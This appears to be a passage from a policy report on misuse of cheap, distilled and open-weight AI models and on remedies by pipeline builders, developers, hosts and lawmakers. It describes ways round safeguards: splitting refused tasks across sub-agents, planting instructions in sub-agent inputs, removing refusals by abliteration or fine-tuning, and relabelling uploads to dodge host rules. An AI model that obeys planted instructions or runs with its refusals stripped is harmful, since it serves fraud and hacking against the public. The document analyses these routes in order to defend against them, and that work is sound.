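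Meta also changed its own policy in November 2024, days after the news about ChatBIT, to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. A task such as summarising intelligence reports could then be permitted for an American company but breach the policy for a Chinese one. There are ordinary political reasons for this distinction, but a model can't apply it because the request looks the same from either side.

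This is also why the case for compliant military models doesn't justify giving them to everyone. FitzGerald and colleagues want to remove only the refusals that obstruct a mission and to keep protections against harms like harassment and impersonation. They also want strong security around the finished model. If its weights leaked, a terrorist could ask the Special Forces veteran's question and get the same answer.

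Licence terms are hard to enforce once weights are public, as RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, notes in its discussion of ChatBIT. Meta would first have to discover the breach, and ChatBIT came to light only because its makers published a paper that named Llama. Meta would then need a court whose orders the user had to obey. The threat of a lawsuit can deter an American contractor, but a laboratory that serves the PLA has little to fear from it.

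Developers have more control over closed models than open ones, but not complete control. Anthropic told Reuters that it doesn't sell access to Claude in China and monitors for violations, yet the researchers at the North University of China obtained text from Haiku. Anthropic can close a violating account when it finds one, but it can't take back the training data or the model built from it.

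## What can developers, hosts and governments do about it?

Developers can do the most about misuse of cheap models, because only they can test and change a model before anyone else has a copy. People who build agent pipelines can protect their own systems at little expense, but not anyone else's. Once a model's weights are public, hosts can make it harder to find or run, but they can't recall existing copies. Several governments have passed laws on AI models, but the duties that concern misuse mostly don't cover small and distilled models, which need less computing power than the level where those duties start.

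### Pipeline builders

A sub-agent can't judge a task without being told the task's purpose, so the simplest remedy is to include the purpose in the brief. In Ding and colleagues' small experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm far less often when it had the user's original instruction instead of the orchestrator's list of subtasks. The researchers had picked tasks where delegation was already known to cause trouble, so the benefit in ordinary work is probably smaller. But adding a 500-token statement of purpose to each of 200 sub-agents' briefs would use only 100,000 more tokens, which cost one cent with Haiku 5.5. One drawback is that an outsider who takes over a sub-agent with a planted instruction could learn the purpose.

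A builder can also have a model check requests or actions before the software carries them out. Pan and colleagues' advance check nearly tripled the refusal rate for harmful agent tasks, even though each model was checking its own work. A stronger model might catch more, but the builder has to limit what it reads to keep costs down. In the 200-page example, having Fable 5.2 re-read every web page would cost $4.00 and cancel most of the saving. Having it check only 20 proposed actions of 1,000 tokens each would cost 16 cents.

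Limiting a sub-agent's tools helps when the harm would come from an action. A sub-agent that only reads web pages doesn't need to send email or run code, and without those tools it can't follow a planted instruction to do either. Limiting tools does less to prevent harmful text. Lee and colleagues' attack succeeded about as often in two scientific harnesses with the tools switched off as with them on.

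An operator who means harm will leave all of this out, along with the filters that some developers release with open weights. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, these filters help prevent accidental misuse and deter unskilled attackers, but anyone with the weights can easily disable them.

### Developers of closed models

A company that runs its own models can extend its flagship's safeguards to its cheaper tiers, as Anthropic has partly done by giving Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 the same biological filters. Extending every safeguard would block more legitimate users and prevent little harm where a free model could do the same work. A more selective option would be to look more closely at what an account sends to the cheap model just after the flagship has refused one of its requests. This could catch someone who splits up a refused task within one company's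 products, but not someone who takes the pieces elsewhere.

Companies can also verify who their customers are, as OpenAI does for its specialised security models. Toh and Jain want a general system for this, run by independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Under their plan, anyone could download a small model meant for teaching. Researchers and businesses would have to register, and in some cases prove their identity, to use more capable models. The public couldn't download the most capable ones.

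Under this proposal, a model's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The model is placed in the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a low price or small size wouldn't be enough to keep it in the open tier. Autonomy runs from level 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to level 4, for one that can, for example, acquire resources or create sub-agents. Levels 3 and 4 move a system towards the most restricted tier.

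That scale is hard to apply to open-weight models, because much of a model's autonomy comes from the harness. The same copy of GLM-5.3-Flash could answer questions in a chat window or direct a team of agents. If regulators assumed the most autonomous use, they would have to restrict nearly every capable open-weight model.

### Before publishing the weights

A developer publishing a model's weights needs to know what people could do with an altered copy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, recommends that developers attack their own models before release, including by fine-tuning them for harmful tasks and editing their weights. OpenAI researchers published a study of this kind in August 2025, in which they adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with other open and closed models.

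The framework assumes a capable attacker because a release reaches everyone at once. Most people can't alter a large model themselves, but a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish a copy that anyone can run. Stokel-Walker reports that in one set of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. Anthropic published this in September, after the weights were out. If the developer had found the same result before release, it could have reconsidered publishing the weights.

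The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish a green-zone model if the risk is acceptable even from altered copies. A yellow-zone model should have a restricted or staged release, and a red-zone model shouldn't be released until its developer has reassessed it. Because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, the framework sets stricter limits on the capabilities of open models than on those of closed ones.

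Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners for testing, then broadened access, and released the weights last. The framework presents this staged release as good practice, but the released model's safeguards were still easy to bypass. Staging gives testers time to find such weaknesses, but it helps only if the developer fixes them before releasing the weights. Defenders also had only two weeks to prepare, compared with the months that Anthropic's partners had with Mythos Preview.

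For models well below the frontier, the framework recommends only lighter measures, such as simplified tests and industry self-governance, because a model adds little risk if people can already get something equivalent. This is sensible for a 2-billion-parameter model that writes ordinary letters, but less reassuring for a model like GLM-5.3-Flash, which can be well behind the best closed models and still build a browser exploit. An attack doesn't become less harmful because newer models can carry out worse ones. The framework itself warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up.

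### Hosts

Hugging Face can remove an altered model or suspend the account that uploaded it, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The policy dates from April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by October 2026, despite rapid growth in abliterated models on the site.

Hugging Face's ban on hacking models depends on what a model was designed to do, so an uploader can avoid it by describing the model differently. After Hugging Face removed the GLM-5.3 copy labelled for attacks, the same uploader's plainly named abliterated version stayed up, though users have to accept conditions before downloading it. Stokel-Walker also found another GLM-5.3 derivative whose uploader described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. That seems to break the rule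 as written, so Hugging Face could act on it without a new policy.

The policy treats two other dangers differently. As ConductAtlas reads it, people must take steps before uploading anything to reduce the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. This duty depends on what a model could do, regardless of what its uploader intended. Removing a model's refusals increases that risk, so many uploads of these modified models might be hard to defend under this rule, even if their makers never mention terrorism.

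Hugging Face says that instead of removing a high-risk model, it can make the model less visible on the site, ask for it to be made private, or restrict who can download it. These measures would suit models with both research and criminal uses better than simply leaving them up or taking them down.

GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, allows material that can help both attackers and defenders. It restricts such material only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an attack in progress. This rule can work for exploit code, because investigators may recognise the code in an attack. It would seldom work for a model, because investigators usually can't tell from an exploit which model wrote it.

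Taking a model down from one site doesn't remove it from others. After pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A takedown can still deter casual users, and it matters more for a model of hundreds of gigabytes, because fewer people can store and share copies.

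Companies that rent out computing power can limit misuse in ways that takedowns cannot. Few people own a machine that can run the full GLM-5.3, so identity checks and monitoring by these companies could affect many of its users. The checks seem weak at present, because Ament and colleagues met no resistance from hosts during their Firefox work. Stronger checks wouldn't affect models that run on a laptop, and an attacker with a hijacked cloud account could get around some of the checks.

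### Which laws apply to a cheap model?

Whether a law on AI models covers a particular model mostly depends on how many arithmetic operations it took to train it. The European Union's AI Act uses two thresholds, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. The Commission normally treats a language model trained with more than about 10²³ operations as "general-purpose", and its provider must meet certain duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must then test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents.

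The guidelines give a formula for estimating training operations in many models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The largest training set among the Commission's examples has 36 trillion tokens. The table shows how many parameters a model trained on that many tokens would need to reach each threshold.

| Threshold | Training operations | Parameters needed |
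|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 0.46 billion |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 46 billion |
| California and New York, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 463 billion |

By this measure, the EU's basic duties apply even to some models that run on a laptop, but its duties on misuse don't. For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, the closest equivalent to P is the number of active parameters. GLM-5.3-Flash has 18 billion active parameters, so training it on 36 trillion tokens would take about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the systemic-risk threshold. Its actual training may have used more or less.

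An open licence reduces the duties further. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but neither does much to prevent fraud or hacking. Providers can verify users before a download and add proportionate licence terms against dangerous uses without losing the exemption.

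According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It could therefore act against an unusually capable cheap model without a new law. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine providers who break the rules.

**Distilled models.** A developer who distils a model has to count the operations that generated the training answers, including discarded ones, unless the answers are public. The developer doesn't have to count the operations that trained the teacher. Generating the answers usually adds little to the total. Each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a teacher with 100 billion active parameters would use about 2 × 10²¹ operations to write 10 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the systemic-risk threshold. But a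 developer who starts from an existing model's weights has to count the operations that produced them, so two equally small models can fall on different sides of the threshold depending on how they were made.

**Altered models.** Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. For a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, that means about 12 trillion tokens of further training. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models used about 300 million tokens, one forty-thousandth of that amount, and abliteration requires no training.

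A person who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result is very unlikely to have a provider's duties. But the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and a court could decide that removing refusals changes the systemic risk significantly, however little computing power it takes. The original developer may bear more responsibility. The Commission holds people who modify a model responsible for very large changes partly because the original developer couldn't reasonably foresee the effects. This suggests that developers should foresee small, common changes such as refusal removal, and cover them in the risk assessment of any model with systemic risk.

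California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The fullest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than that, but the duties cover only their frontier models. Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna would count only if its own training passed the threshold, and neither company discloses even how many parameters its model has. The law has no separate rule for distilled models. A person who alters a frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer unless they use more than 10²⁶ operations themselves.

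SB 53 also focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The AI fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 was spread over thousands of complaints, so none of it is likely to qualify. California's legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year. But its task is to keep the definitions focused on the frontier, so it may recommend a higher threshold, which would leave cheap models further outside the law.

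New York came closest to covering distilled models. The RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing power, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). An amendment in March 2026 removed that clause and kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Even the original clause would probably have missed many small distilled models, which can cost far less than $5 million to make.

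### The case against restricting open weights

Restricting open models would take useful tools away from many people who mean no harm. Security teams can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines. Researchers who study how models work internally often need the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that open models let people in poorer countries build on systems they couldn't afford to train, and adapt them to languages that commercial developers neglect. These benefits are real, although Z.ai has a commercial interest in promoting them, just as Anthropic has one in warning about the dangers of open models.

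Defenders have the most direct complaint about safeguards on closed models, which can block their work. In July 2026 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, claimed that the open-weight model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that the figure comes from one developer who used the model. This single account illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

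Sacks also argued that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle would only make the United States less competitive. This is a strong objection to a purely American restriction, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. GLM-5.3, for example, would still be available if American companies stopped publishing weights.

European law has a wider reach. The European Commission considers a model to be on the EU market once someone uploads it to a public download site, even if the developer is in China. If the developer clearly excludes the EU, the duties fall instead on any company that builds the model into a product for Europeans. Neither rule removes copies that criminals already have.

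Chinese rules could influence Chinese developers more directly. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has called on model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. These recommendations could make careless releases less common, but a list of prohibited uses won't stop someone who has already decided to commit a crime.

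### What has changed since 2024?

The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications policy, examined open-weight AI models in 2024. According to Toh and Jain, it concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting them, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act as capabilities grew.

The evidence about capability has changed most since then. The best open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones at hacking, and removing refusals has become easier. Monitoring has also improved, because American, British and Japanese government testers now publish measurements of what open models can do.

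Evidence of actual harm has changed much less. The scammers and spies in the best-documented cases used closed models. Some misuse of private copies must go unseen, which makes the amount of harm uncertain but doesn't prove that it is large.

The new evidence therefore supports restricting the most capable future releases more than it supports restricting open models in general. Banning small models would harm many honest users and do little to hinder criminals, who already have copies of similar models. Even a restriction on only the most capable open models would harm defenders, because those are the ones they most want.

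Governments also can't wait for proof of harm from a particular model before deciding whether its developer may publish it, because by then people will already have copies. They have to decide before release, using tests of what the model can do, including with its refusals removed, and a judgment about how much of that people could already do without it.
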